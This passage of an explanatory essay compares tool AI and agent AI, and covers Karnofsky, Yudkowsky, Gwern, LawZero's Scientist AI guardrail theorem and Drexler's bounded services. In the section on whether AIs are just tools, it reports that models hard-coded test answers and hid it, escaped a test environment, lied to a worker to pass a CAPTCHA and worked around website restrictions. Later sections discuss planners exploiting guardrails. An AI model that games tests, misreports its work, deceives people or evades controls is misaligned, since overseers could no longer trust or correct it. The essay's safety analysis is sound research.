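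Steering thus works unevenly across concepts, prompts and models, and developers can't tell from a capability profile where it will work. If the hypothetical hospital wanted its assistant to express more doubt, a steering strength that worked for summaries of drug trials might have no effect on chart readings, or might make them incoherent. Staff would have to test each kind of task separately, and measure accuracy as well as tone.

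## Whether AI tools without goals are easier to control

Prompts, training and steering vectors are all ways to influence what an AI system does. An older idea is to build powerful AI that has no goals of its own, and so no reason to resist or mislead people. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Researchers still disagree about whether such a tool would be safe, and whether people would keep it free of goals.

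### Karnofsky's map and Yudkowsky's reply

The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, hoped to design a superintelligent agent whose goals suited humanity. Karnofsky thought such an agent would be extremely dangerous even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, mainly because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

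His alternative works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In almost all software, and probably in any intelligent system, choosing an action and carrying it out are separate steps.
2. Programmers can therefore have the system display the options and their scores instead of carrying one out.
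3. Such a system isn't trying to bring anything about, so it has no reason to mislead the people who read its output.
4. People can examine the options and reject the bad ones.
5. Powerful AI would therefore be far safer as a tool than as an agent, and still extremely useful.

Karnofsky also expected powerful AI to be a tool by default, because nearly all existing software could run as one. For example, IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

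Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He thought the proposal sounded safe only because it was in English, which left out what a programmer would have to specify. Nobody had explained how the tool would work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search for a good plan or explain the plan it found. His reply can also be set out in steps:

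1. A planner can't try every option, so the plan it finds depends on how it searches as well as on the goal.
2. The most valuable plans will often be too complicated for people to check.
3. Designers will then want the system to choose explanations that people can understand.
4. To do this, it must predict how people will react to each explanation and select among them by some measure of success.
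5. A system can score well on such a measure in ways nobody wanted, so a safe tool requires much of the same work as a safe agent.

The Rubik's Cube shows how hard it can be to search for a solution. A computer can easily calculate where any sequence of moves leads, but researchers took decades to write a program that could solve every position in at most 20 moves. Checking a solution can also be hard. If a DNA sequence supposedly produces a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm by reading it that the protein would fold as predicted, though a laboratory could make a little of the protein and test it. A plan for reforming an economy is harder to check because it cannot be tested this way.

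Yudkowsky gives a reader's example of a bad explanation, in which a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells the patient that death is certain, the patient despairs and dies by suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. This can happen only if the tool chooses its words by their effect on the patient. A designer could prevent this with a fixed display, as in Google Maps, but a fixed display of a chess computer's reasons for a move would be a tree of billions of positions. With very complicated plans, people may have to choose between a plan they can't understand and an explanation that the system picked for its effect on them.

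### Affordances, goals and intelligence

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system favours some outcomes over others and acts accordingly. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason efficiently.

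A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning, but a predictor need not favour any outcome. Suppose 30% of patients with similar records return to hospital within a month. A model trained with the usual loss, the one used for next-token prediction, does best by predicting 30%. If training instead counts every returning patient twice, the model does best by predicting 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. Fornasiere and colleagues count this kind of weighting as a preference, though it is a very weak one because it would not make the model try to bring patients back.

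They argue that removing any one part of agency greatly reduces the risk. A brilliant system with strong goals can't affect the world without affordances, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. Their organisation, LawZero, is building Scientist AI, a system with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

This division helps locate the weak points in Karnofsky's argument. A tool that displays a plan instead of carrying it out lacks most affordances, though the display can still influence its reader. The tool can still be goal-directed, since a chess engine that only prints its moves still selects them to win. Whether a tool has an incentive to mislead people therefore depends on how developers trained it and how it selects its explanations. People's ability to reject bad plans depends on how far the tool's intelligence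 exceeds theirs in the relevant field.

### Three ways a tool might become an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, considers a very capable tool that is asked for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources at hand. He argues that because the tool is one of those resources, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so regularly, that the tool is an agent in practice.

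A reader objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would do that. Armstrong replied that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan could still create an agent. This seems right, but his argument requires a tool that evaluates plans only by their results and has enough information about itself to include itself in those plans. He said he could construct a simple example, but acknowledged that it was unclear how far it applied to real systems.

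A participant in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, remarked that people on the internet had quickly turned language models into agents. They did this by calling a model repeatedly and feeding the results back in.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives a commercial reason for this. Gwern is a pseudonymous independent researcher. If a person's checks take up a share $h$ of the time for a job, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

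$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If checking takes up half the time a job needs, a machine that does the rest ten times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast, and no machine can more than double the job's speed. In high-frequency trading, a firm that had to do this checking would lose to one that didn't.

People may also stop improving on what the AI would do alone. Some chess tournaments let people play with the help of programs. Gwern reports that from about 2007, these teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess programs have no large weaknesses at chess. Where an AI's abilities are uneven, having a person cover its weaknesses is worth some delay.

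Karnofsky had anticipated that people might build agents to gain power quickly. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore MIRI's theory of safe goals too, and that the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply is a fair criticism of MIRI's plans at the time, but it doesn't show how anyone would restrain ordinary companies competing on speed.

Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their own data and computation. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, and a system has to find the melting point to within a tenth of a degree. If it uses each result to choose the next test temperature, it can halve the range every time and needs about ten tests. If it picked temperatures at random, it would need on the order of a thousand. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first reached professional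 level by learning from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that the records didn't contain.

Karnofsky answered that a tool can print a request for data and let people decide whether to collect them. This keeps most of the benefit when tests are few and slow, as in a laboratory, but not when a system needs millions of attempts. Many of the choices Gwern lists, such as which part of an image to analyse or which examples to train on, also take place inside the computer, so a system can make them without being able to act outside it, for example by sending an email. Even AlphaGo acted only in simulated games while it learned, and its developers could have used the trained system as a tool that suggests moves to people.

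Gwern's examples therefore give little reason to think that an intelligent system needs ways to act on the outside world. They better support the claim that training for results produces goal-directedness, since AlphaGo chooses moves to win even if it only displays them.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, makes a similar argument. Developers can't just specify that a model should be docile. They train it to succeed at hard tasks, and the training strengthens whatever leads to success, including persistence and any cheating that goes unnoticed. Models should therefore become more driven as they become more effective. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't solve a programming problem, it sometimes wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected, and users reported that it hid this. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test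 environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out bots.

In all three cases, a model persisted with a task someone had given it, as did the Claude models that worked around website restrictions in 2026. None of this demonstrates a goal that outlasts the task, and according to a participant in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, GPT-4's testers had to coax and prod the model. The trend towards longer tasks is better evidence for MIRI's authors, because longer tasks require more initiative, and a system that works towards one objective for months would have more occasions to treat a person's correction as an obstacle.

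### Intelligence from prediction

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, by contrast, compares language models to forklifts in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). A forklift has no goals of its own, but its driver can lift more than a champion weightlifter. Barak suggests that a language model could similarly supply intelligence to the person or AI agent using it.

Barak's main evidence is how developers spent their computing power. He estimated that about 99.9% of the computation for a model such as GPT-3.5 went into predicting text, and that the rest turned the predictor into a useful chatbot. Training at this scale is possible because the data for prediction already exist. A model can't take trillions of learning steps if it has to act and wait for the world to respond each time.

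Barak accepts that people will build agents and that agents will be useful. He expects many of them to use the same predictor, which would make many competing agents more likely than a single dominant one. He adds that a future with many competing agents might be no safer.

The 99.9% figure describes an earlier generation of models. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord of Oxford University calls 2018 to 2023 the era of scaling up prediction, after which developers turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, all the improvement came from what the company did after pre-training.

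Other work by Ord partly supports Barak. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation to answer. He concludes that the rapid gains came from a very low starting point and couldn't continue for long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient. Reinforcement learning also lets models do things that they couldn't do before with any amount of extra computation.

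GPT-4 is good evidence for Barak's central claim, since it had wide knowledge and showed little initiative. But his estimate is discouraging, because if developers needed only a thousandth of the computation to turn a predictor into a chatbot, turning one into an agent may also take little computation, and anyone with access to the weights could do it.

### What an economy might gain from agents

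Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, estimates how strong the incentive to build agents could be. The study, from the research organisation RAND, compares two deliberately extreme economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people to work and do research. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers, and their number can grow with investment in computers. Total output $Y$ in the two worlds is

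$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{\alpha}(AL)^{1-\alpha} \qquad Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{\alpha}\left[A(L + \omega N)\right]^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is physical capital, $A$ the level of technology, $L$ the number of human workers and $N$ the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of $\omega$ people. Sytsma sets $\omega$ between 1 and 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.35. Research raises $A$. Tools increase each human researcher's output by between 10% and 90%, whereas agents add new researchers.

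Many of these values are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations:

| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No further effect from AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agents add 3.8 percentage points of growth a year on average, with a median of 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, though a few runs with explosive growth raise that average. Compounding the median growth rates over 20 years makes it only about 1.65 times as large, which is still a large difference. In about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power, Tool World's economy grew faster by roughly a tenth of a percentage point a year.

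Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment, so that every agent does useful work and none causes harm. The model also leaves out political resistance and the cost of moving to the new economy. The results are therefore an upper bound on the benefits of agents, and don't show whether building them would be wise. Sytsma calculates that safety and other benefits outside the model would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to justify staying with tools until 2045. Anyone who sees a substantial chance of catastrophe could easily value safety at more than that.

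The comparison is also only a limited test of Karnofsky's proposal, because his tool would be as intelligent as an agent, whereas Tool World has only narrow systems that can't double a researcher's output. By definition, Tool World's growth depends on the number of people. Some of the 3.8 points therefore come from the agents' greater intelligence and numbers, and the model can't separate these effects from the value of letting the agents act.

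### The predictions and the agents of 2026

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that he had once suspected that experts ignored MIRI's warnings because they had something like the tool idea in mind. But after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, he saw no AI researcher use the idea to answer it. In his longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he adds two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He still thought tools had some potential, but saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

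In the 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because GPT-4 was more general than supporters of AI tools would have predicted but much less of an agent than their opponents would have expected from a system that could pass a law school entrance test. Another thought AI was clearly heading towards agents, and promised to admit being very wrong if, five years later, leading systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions on their own.

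Agents became the default, and it took much less than five years to settle the question. Karnofsky's 2012 forecast was therefore wrong, and his 2016 doubts were well founded. By May 2026, METR could no longer reliably measure the length of the software tasks that the best agents could complete. Companies sell these agents because customers want finished work, much as Gwern predicted.

His proposal has held up better than his forecast, because developers can still make an agent display each action and wait for approval. But a tool and an agent can share the same weights, which supports Yudkowsky's point that they would be very similar internally. If reinforcement learning has made a model persistent or deceptive, taking away its access to email doesn't change those tendencies.

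Neither Karnofsky nor MIRI was quite right about how AI systems would work. Karnofsky imagined a program that lists options with scores anyone can read, and MIRI expected an agent that maximises an explicit measure of value. Today's models are trained networks with no such list or measure that an engineer could look up.

### Accidents without goals

People lose control of an AI system when it keeps working towards an outcome despite their efforts to stop it. A system needs all three parts of agency to do this deliberately. Misdirection is when people get something they didn't intend because they asked for the wrong thing, or because the system misunderstood or failed. This can happen even if the system has no goals, and it can happen without affordances if a person acts on the output.

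The hypothetical hospital's assistant could be a pure tool that only displays its chart readings. It would still misread 40 of every 100 charts, and a doctor who relied on its readings could harm patients. Gwern warns that a tool may be safe in the sense that it isn't an agent, but very unsafe outside routine use. A tool's training data often come from experts, who avoid the worst mistakes, so the data may include few examples of what those mistakes lead to.

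A tool can also do harm when every answer it gives is correct. In Braess's paradox, a new road makes everyone's journey longer, and Gwern notes that map programs can have the same effect. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A map program then finds a short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so this is the best route for each driver whatever the others do. When they all take it, each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, which is 15 minutes longer than before, even though the program gave every driver the best advice available.

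Uneven capability makes misdirection more likely. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system with superhuman skill but no common sense might pursue a narrowly defined objective without anticipating the consequences, or help someone who intends harm. Such a system can cause harm without lasting goals of its own if it is given a badly specified task and has enough skill to carry it out.

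Morris and colleagues argue the opposite, that a very uneven system lacks the breadth to act alone, and that people who have to fill its gaps will also be watching it. Planning an attack with a biological weapon, for example, takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge. They therefore suggest watching for improvement in a model's weakest abilities, and they want experiments on how unevenness relates to actual risk.

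The two arguments are compatible because they concern different dangers. Gaps in ability make accidents more likely and a deliberate escape less likely. The balance between these dangers shifts as developers fill the gaps, and this can happen quickly, as when the weakness on ARC-AGI-3 disappeared within eight months. Anyone who counts on a particular weakness for safety has to test for it again with every new model.

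People can also fill a gap in a specialist's abilities without a new model, by using software to connect it to other systems that have the abilities it lacks. Testing each model alone would miss what the combined system can do. Morris and colleagues suggest measuring the unevenness of whole systems as well as models, and the whole system is what matters for this purpose.

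## Training a predictor that has no goals

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for powerful AI that never acquires goals in training. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, a neural network that estimates probabilities, and gives a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to make the network dangerous.

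Bengio traces unwanted goals to both stages of ordinary training. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text by people, who have goals such as staying alive, and reinforcement learning rewards the model's answers for what they achieve. Scientist AI therefore changes both the data and the training rule.

### Separating claims from facts

The Flat Earth Society's website says that the Earth "is constantly accelerating upward". An ordinary language model that trains on this sentence becomes slightly more likely to write it. Before training on it, LawZero would rewrite the sentence as a record that the society's website made this claim in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false, and it is useful evidence about the society.

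Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization. They put nearly all text in the attributed form and reserve the plain form, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun", for measurements, proofs and the output of programs that someone has run. They specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't give a finished method.

A network trained only on attributed claims might learn who says what but not who is right. So whenever the predictor explains why someone made a claim, it must include the claim being true among the possible explanations and give that explanation a probability. The truth of the claim is a latent variable, meaning the data don't show it directly.

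Suppose, using invented figures, that the predictor initially assigns a 50% chance to a drug lowering blood pressure. A careful journal has a 90% chance of reporting that the drug works if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. After such a report, the predictor's estimate should rise to 90%. The manufacturer would advertise that the drug works whether or not it does, so a thousand copies of the advertisement should leave the estimate at 50%.

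Ordinary models already avoid repeating some popular falsehoods. In an interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the host pointed out to Bengio that these models rarely generate claims that the Earth is flat. Bengio largely agreed, and said widely shared prejudices were a better example of what they learn.

Users would ask questions in the plain form to get an estimate of what is true instead of what a person would say. This works only if the plain form keeps its meaning in subjects such as politics, where almost every training record is an attributed claim. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts that he can't completely rule out a change in this meaning. For example, "X is true" might come to mean "most experts would say X", and few tests would reveal the difference because the two usually agree. Bengio and colleagues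 propose checking that answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions, which would catch some changes in meaning but probably not this one.

### Learning only from the past

Training pushes the network's answers towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions and the data:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context and $D_n$ is the set of $n$ training records. The prior $P_0$ gives the probabilities before any data and favours simpler explanations. The training objective reaches zero only when the network gives the same answer as $P_n$ to every question. Nobody can calculate $P_n$ exactly for questions about the real world, so the network can only approximate it.

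Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports its approximation of $P_n$ regardless of what effects the answer will have. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the data may be poor or the network too small.

The proposal requires consequence invariance, which means that nothing in the training process may reward or select a network for what happens after people receive its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out deploying several saved versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, because a system selected for future accuracy could gain by making the world easier to predict. Later events may enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

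A company would find this rule hard to follow. If it withdrew one version because customers complained and kept another that they liked, it would be selecting for consequences, even if its training code followed the rule.

The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. Suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. If the starting assumptions treat up and down alike, a consequence-invariant predictor must too. It can't steer the number to +10 from wherever it is, because it would have to pull equally towards −10. It could still hold the number at zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The definition therefore excludes many goals but not all, and Bengio and colleagues admit that it is difficult to test from a system's behaviour whether the system meets it.

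The network can answer a question directly or with help from a second component, the generator, which proposes hypotheses. Fornasiere and colleagues call the network that assigns probabilities to these hypotheses the estimator. If the question is whether a patient will return to hospital, the generator might suggest that the patient has stopped taking a medicine. Suppose the estimator puts the chance of this at 40%, and the chance of a return at 50% if the patient has stopped and 10% if not. The overall chance of a return is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%, and staff can read the hypothesis used to calculate it.

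Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator need not be trustworthy, since the neutral estimator evaluates whatever hypotheses the generator proposes. If the estimator's probabilities were perfectly consistent with one another, its answer would be 26% whichever hypothesis was used. A real network's probabilities won't be perfectly consistent, so a biased generator could still shift the answer through its choice of hypotheses.

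### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a trusted AI system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it publishes 99%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the outcome is easier to predict in the second case because it is closer to certain. Under log loss, the average penalty is 0.20 for the first forecast and 0.06 for the second. A system rewarded for its accuracy after the event would therefore score better by publishing 99%, even though that forecast would almost certainly ruin the bank.

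Scientist AI's training avoids this by asking what the chance of failure would be if the system published 5%, or 99%, or any other figure. Each of these counterfactual questions has its own correct answer, and the network gains nothing from one announcement over another. Separate code, which people can audit, then looks for a figure $q$ that would still be right once published:

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{the system publishes } q)$$

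$Q$ is the trained network. In the bank example, both 5% and 99% satisfy the equation, and the code can choose the one with less predicted harm. Sometimes no figure satisfies the equation, as when a warning of a traffic jam keeps drivers at home and prevents the jam, while a reassuring forecast brings them out and causes one. The code then has to use the figure that comes closest to satisfying it.

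Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these counterfactual questions accurately is an open problem. One difficulty is that historical data include what happened after the published forecast, but not what would have happened after a different one. There is also no record of how depositors respond to a forecaster far more capable than any before it. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which forecasts influence outcomes. They also assume that past causal mechanisms will continue to operate. This assumption is reasonable for physics, but people may well react differently to forecasts once a very accurate forecaster exists.

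*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a broader form of this difficulty. Correlations alone can't show what causes what, so a system must either act on the world, as reinforcement learning allows, or make causal assumptions. Scientist AI makes causal assumptions, and its data include experiments by other people. Like Karnofsky, Bengio would have the system suggest experiments for others to run, and he adds that a good predictor can estimate how informative each would be. When the data don't settle a question, the predictor should divide its probability among the rival explanations. That would be honest, but it might not help someone who has to decide what to say about the bank.

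### What the safety theorem proves

The designers choose a harmful event $H$, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server so that nobody can shut it down. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the network that produced the answer to estimate how much it would raise the chance of $H$ compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

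Residual harm is the risk that remains with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues measure it in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$:

$$a_H(Q) = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{silent}}}{1-p_{\text{silent}}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{use}}$ is the chance of $H$ if people use the guarded system, and $p_{\text{silent}}$ is the chance of $H$ if the system never answers. If these chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the residual harm is 2.3. A predictor counts as dangerous if its residual harm exceeds a limit the designers set.

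The theorem sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that those in the same band have about the same training loss. It then states that

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of predictors in any band that are dangerous before training, when the weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction. If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

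The proof takes only a few lines because a share that is at most one in a billion in every band is also at most one in a billion overall. It doesn't use honesty or consequence invariance, so the same inequality would hold for a network trained by reinforcement learning, although $C_{\text{bad}}$ might then be enormous. Honesty and consequence invariance are reasons to expect small values for Scientist AI, and the paper supports this expectation with informal arguments and further assumptions.

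### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

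They offer this number only as an illustration, and independence is a poor assumption for a neural network. A predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery would make the same error with every user. If 1% of predictors had this one flaw, the share would be 1% instead of $10^{-20{,}000}$. In an appendix, they give a more detailed argument that doesn't assume independence but still requires harmful patterns of error to remain very rare among predictors with similar losses. They acknowledge that this rarity can disappear if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

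Random networks are harmless mostly because they are incompetent, which also makes Bengio's comparison with them less reassuring. He told 80,000 Hours that his guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do without incredible luck. But the theorem requires dangerous predictors to be rare even among random networks that predict as well as a trained one, and such networks are far too rare to find by sampling. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. That search could refute the claim that they are rare but could not establish it.

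Training might also favour dangerous predictors by accident. To predict human text well, a network has to represent people who plan and deceive, and some of that machinery could influence its own answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a hidden planner would have to keep giving wrong answers about harm, which the objective penalises. This reply is strongest if training includes many questions about the relevant harm, as Bengio and colleagues require, and weaker for kinds of harm nobody thought to ask about.

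The guardrail needs its own assumption because many small risks can add up. If a thousand answers each raised the log-odds of $H$ by 0.01, and the increases added, the odds of $H$ would rise about 22,000-fold. So even if a predictor matches $P_n$ exactly, designers have to show that a whole period of use is safe.

Residual harm is also relative to $P_n$, so a predictor can cause a hazard that the data show no sign of and still count as safe. The theorem also does not cover misuse or isolated honest mistakes, including a single catastrophic wrong answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

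### Simulated agents and real ones

A predictor that understands the world must be able to predict agents, including dishonest ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that predicting a liar is different from lying. If the data suggested a malicious agent was involved, an honest predictor would report a high risk of harm, and the guardrail would become more cautious.

This is a good answer for plain-form questions. But the paper also says that an accurate predictor would retain enough information to reproduce ordinary next-token prediction. Someone could use it to write text, making it a chatbot that imitates people, including their goals. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let the public ask only plain-form questions, and none about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A second copy of the system would filter out forbidden questions. Anyone who obtained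 the weights could remove these limits.

Fornasiere and colleagues also grant that surrounding software can easily give a predictor goals. A program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve some aim, and carry out the best one. Critics used this to argue that the safe predictor would not stay safe for long. Bengio now wants to build such an agent deliberately, because customers want agents. In his extension of the design, which he described to 80,000 Hours in 2026, one network predicts both whether each action would achieve the user's goal and whether it would cause harm.

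A planner that searches through many actions may find the ones that the guardrail misjudges. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. A planner that considered a million harmful actions would find about a hundred that pass. Bengio proposes having the network estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and training the planner not to exploit cases where the guardrail is unsure. This helps if the network gives low estimates where it is likely to be wrong, but the most dangerous errors are those it makes when it is confident.

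Bengio says that the mathematics behind the predictor's guarantee can be reused for agents built on the predictor. But Bengio and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these agents, and LawZero describes them as current research. For now, the published argument applies to a system that answers questions or checks another system's actions.

### Poor data, cost and time

An honest predictor can still be poorly informed. If the hypothetical hospital's assistant can read only 60% of scanned charts correctly, training it to be honest might teach it to report its uncertainty, but wouldn't help it read the handwriting. Bengio expects the predictor to respond to poor data with probabilities far from 0 and 1. He considers this the right way for a guardrail to fail, because an uncertain system should block a risky action. However, a guardrail that was uncertain about most of medicine would also block a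 lot of useful work.

Poor data can also produce confident errors. In the drug example, the estimate rose to 90% because the predictor had learned how reliable the journal was. If ten journals all relied on one faulty trial, the predictor would treat them as ten independent confirmations unless it detected the connection. Attribution makes the connection possible to detect, since the records name their sources, but doesn't guarantee that the predictor will detect it.

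The interview's host, Rob Wiblin, summarises the practical criticism as a worry that Scientist AI may be less sound in practice than in theory, and that matching the leading models could cost so much that it arrives too late to matter. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and LawZero has since announced a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. Bengio thinks a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. He expects training to cost about as much as for ordinary models, because it uses the same kinds of network and much of the same text. A company that wanted both an ordinary agent and an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor it would need roughly twice the computing power.

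Bengio suggests that a guardrail could be smaller, since it only has to predict harm. But he criticises existing small monitors because a more capable agent might find loopholes in them. A small Scientist AI could have the same weakness, even if it were completely honest.

LawZero is addressing the problem of time by starting with something modest. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. LawZero could produce one fairly cheaply by fine-tuning an existing model on attributed text with the new objective. The guarantee would not apply, because it requires training from random weights, and the model might keep goals from its earlier training. It could still be a useful second check if its errors differed from those of the agent it monitored, but companies would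 have to test for that, as with any other monitor.

Bengio and colleagues propose experiments but report none. Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would fine-tune a larger model and measure whether it becomes less deceptive as training continues, without becoming less capable.

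His team had already run into a difficulty with the second kind, because benchmark scores fell when they fine-tuned open models on almost anything. Bengio suspects that the developers had trained most of these models too closely on the benchmarks, so that the original scores overstated the models' abilities. But fine-tuning can also damage real abilities, and a fair test would have to separate the two effects, for example by using new questions that none of the models could have seen.

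## Building large systems from bounded AI components

Whereas Bengio wants to build one AI system that people can trust, Eric Drexler thinks people could use very powerful AI without having to trust any single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues against picturing advanced AI as one mind with goals. He describes a growing set of services, such as translation, design and programming, each of which does a limited task. Together, they could eventually do whatever a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services.

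Drexler's later essays turn this into a design for large projects, modelled on human organisations. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) separates four roles: proposing plans, choosing between them, carrying them out and overseeing the work.

### One project in four roles

Suppose the hypothetical hospital wants to turn 200,000 scanned charts into a research database. With invented details, Drexler's design would work like this:

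1. Several AI models compete to propose plans. One plan has AI read every chart, another has clerks type them in, and a third has AI read the charts and send doubtful entries to clerks. Other models look for flaws, and one notices that the first plan ignores a change in the hospital's abbreviations in 1995.
2. A committee of hospital staff chooses the third plan, after AI advisers have set out the costs and risks of each.
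3. Specialised systems do the work in pieces. One gets 1,000 charts, a budget of $200 and a deadline of Friday. It can read the scans and write to a draft table, but do nothing else.
4. Separate systems reread a sample, check the spending and report to the committee. They find many errors in charts from before 1995, so the committee changes the plan and gives those charts to clerks.

These are roles rather than kinds of software, and Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* allows the same highly capable model to fill any or all of them.

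### Why a bounded task gives little reason to seek power

Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence would lead a system with an open-ended goal to gather resources and protect itself. But the chart reader's task is bounded, so extra money and computers count as costs, and influence after the task ends does nothing to help complete it. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) adds that evolution selected organisms for survival, whereas developers select models for how well they do tasks. A model's weights can also stay fixed while it is in use.

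A deadline limits how far ahead a system has reason to plan, but not what it has reason to do before the deadline. The Claude models that got around website restrictions in 2026, for example, were working on limited tasks. The chart reader's narrow permissions therefore matter as much as its deadline. Training may also fail to produce the bounded goal developers intended. Drexler counts reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, as real risks. He considers them engineering and governance problems, not inevitable results of high capability.

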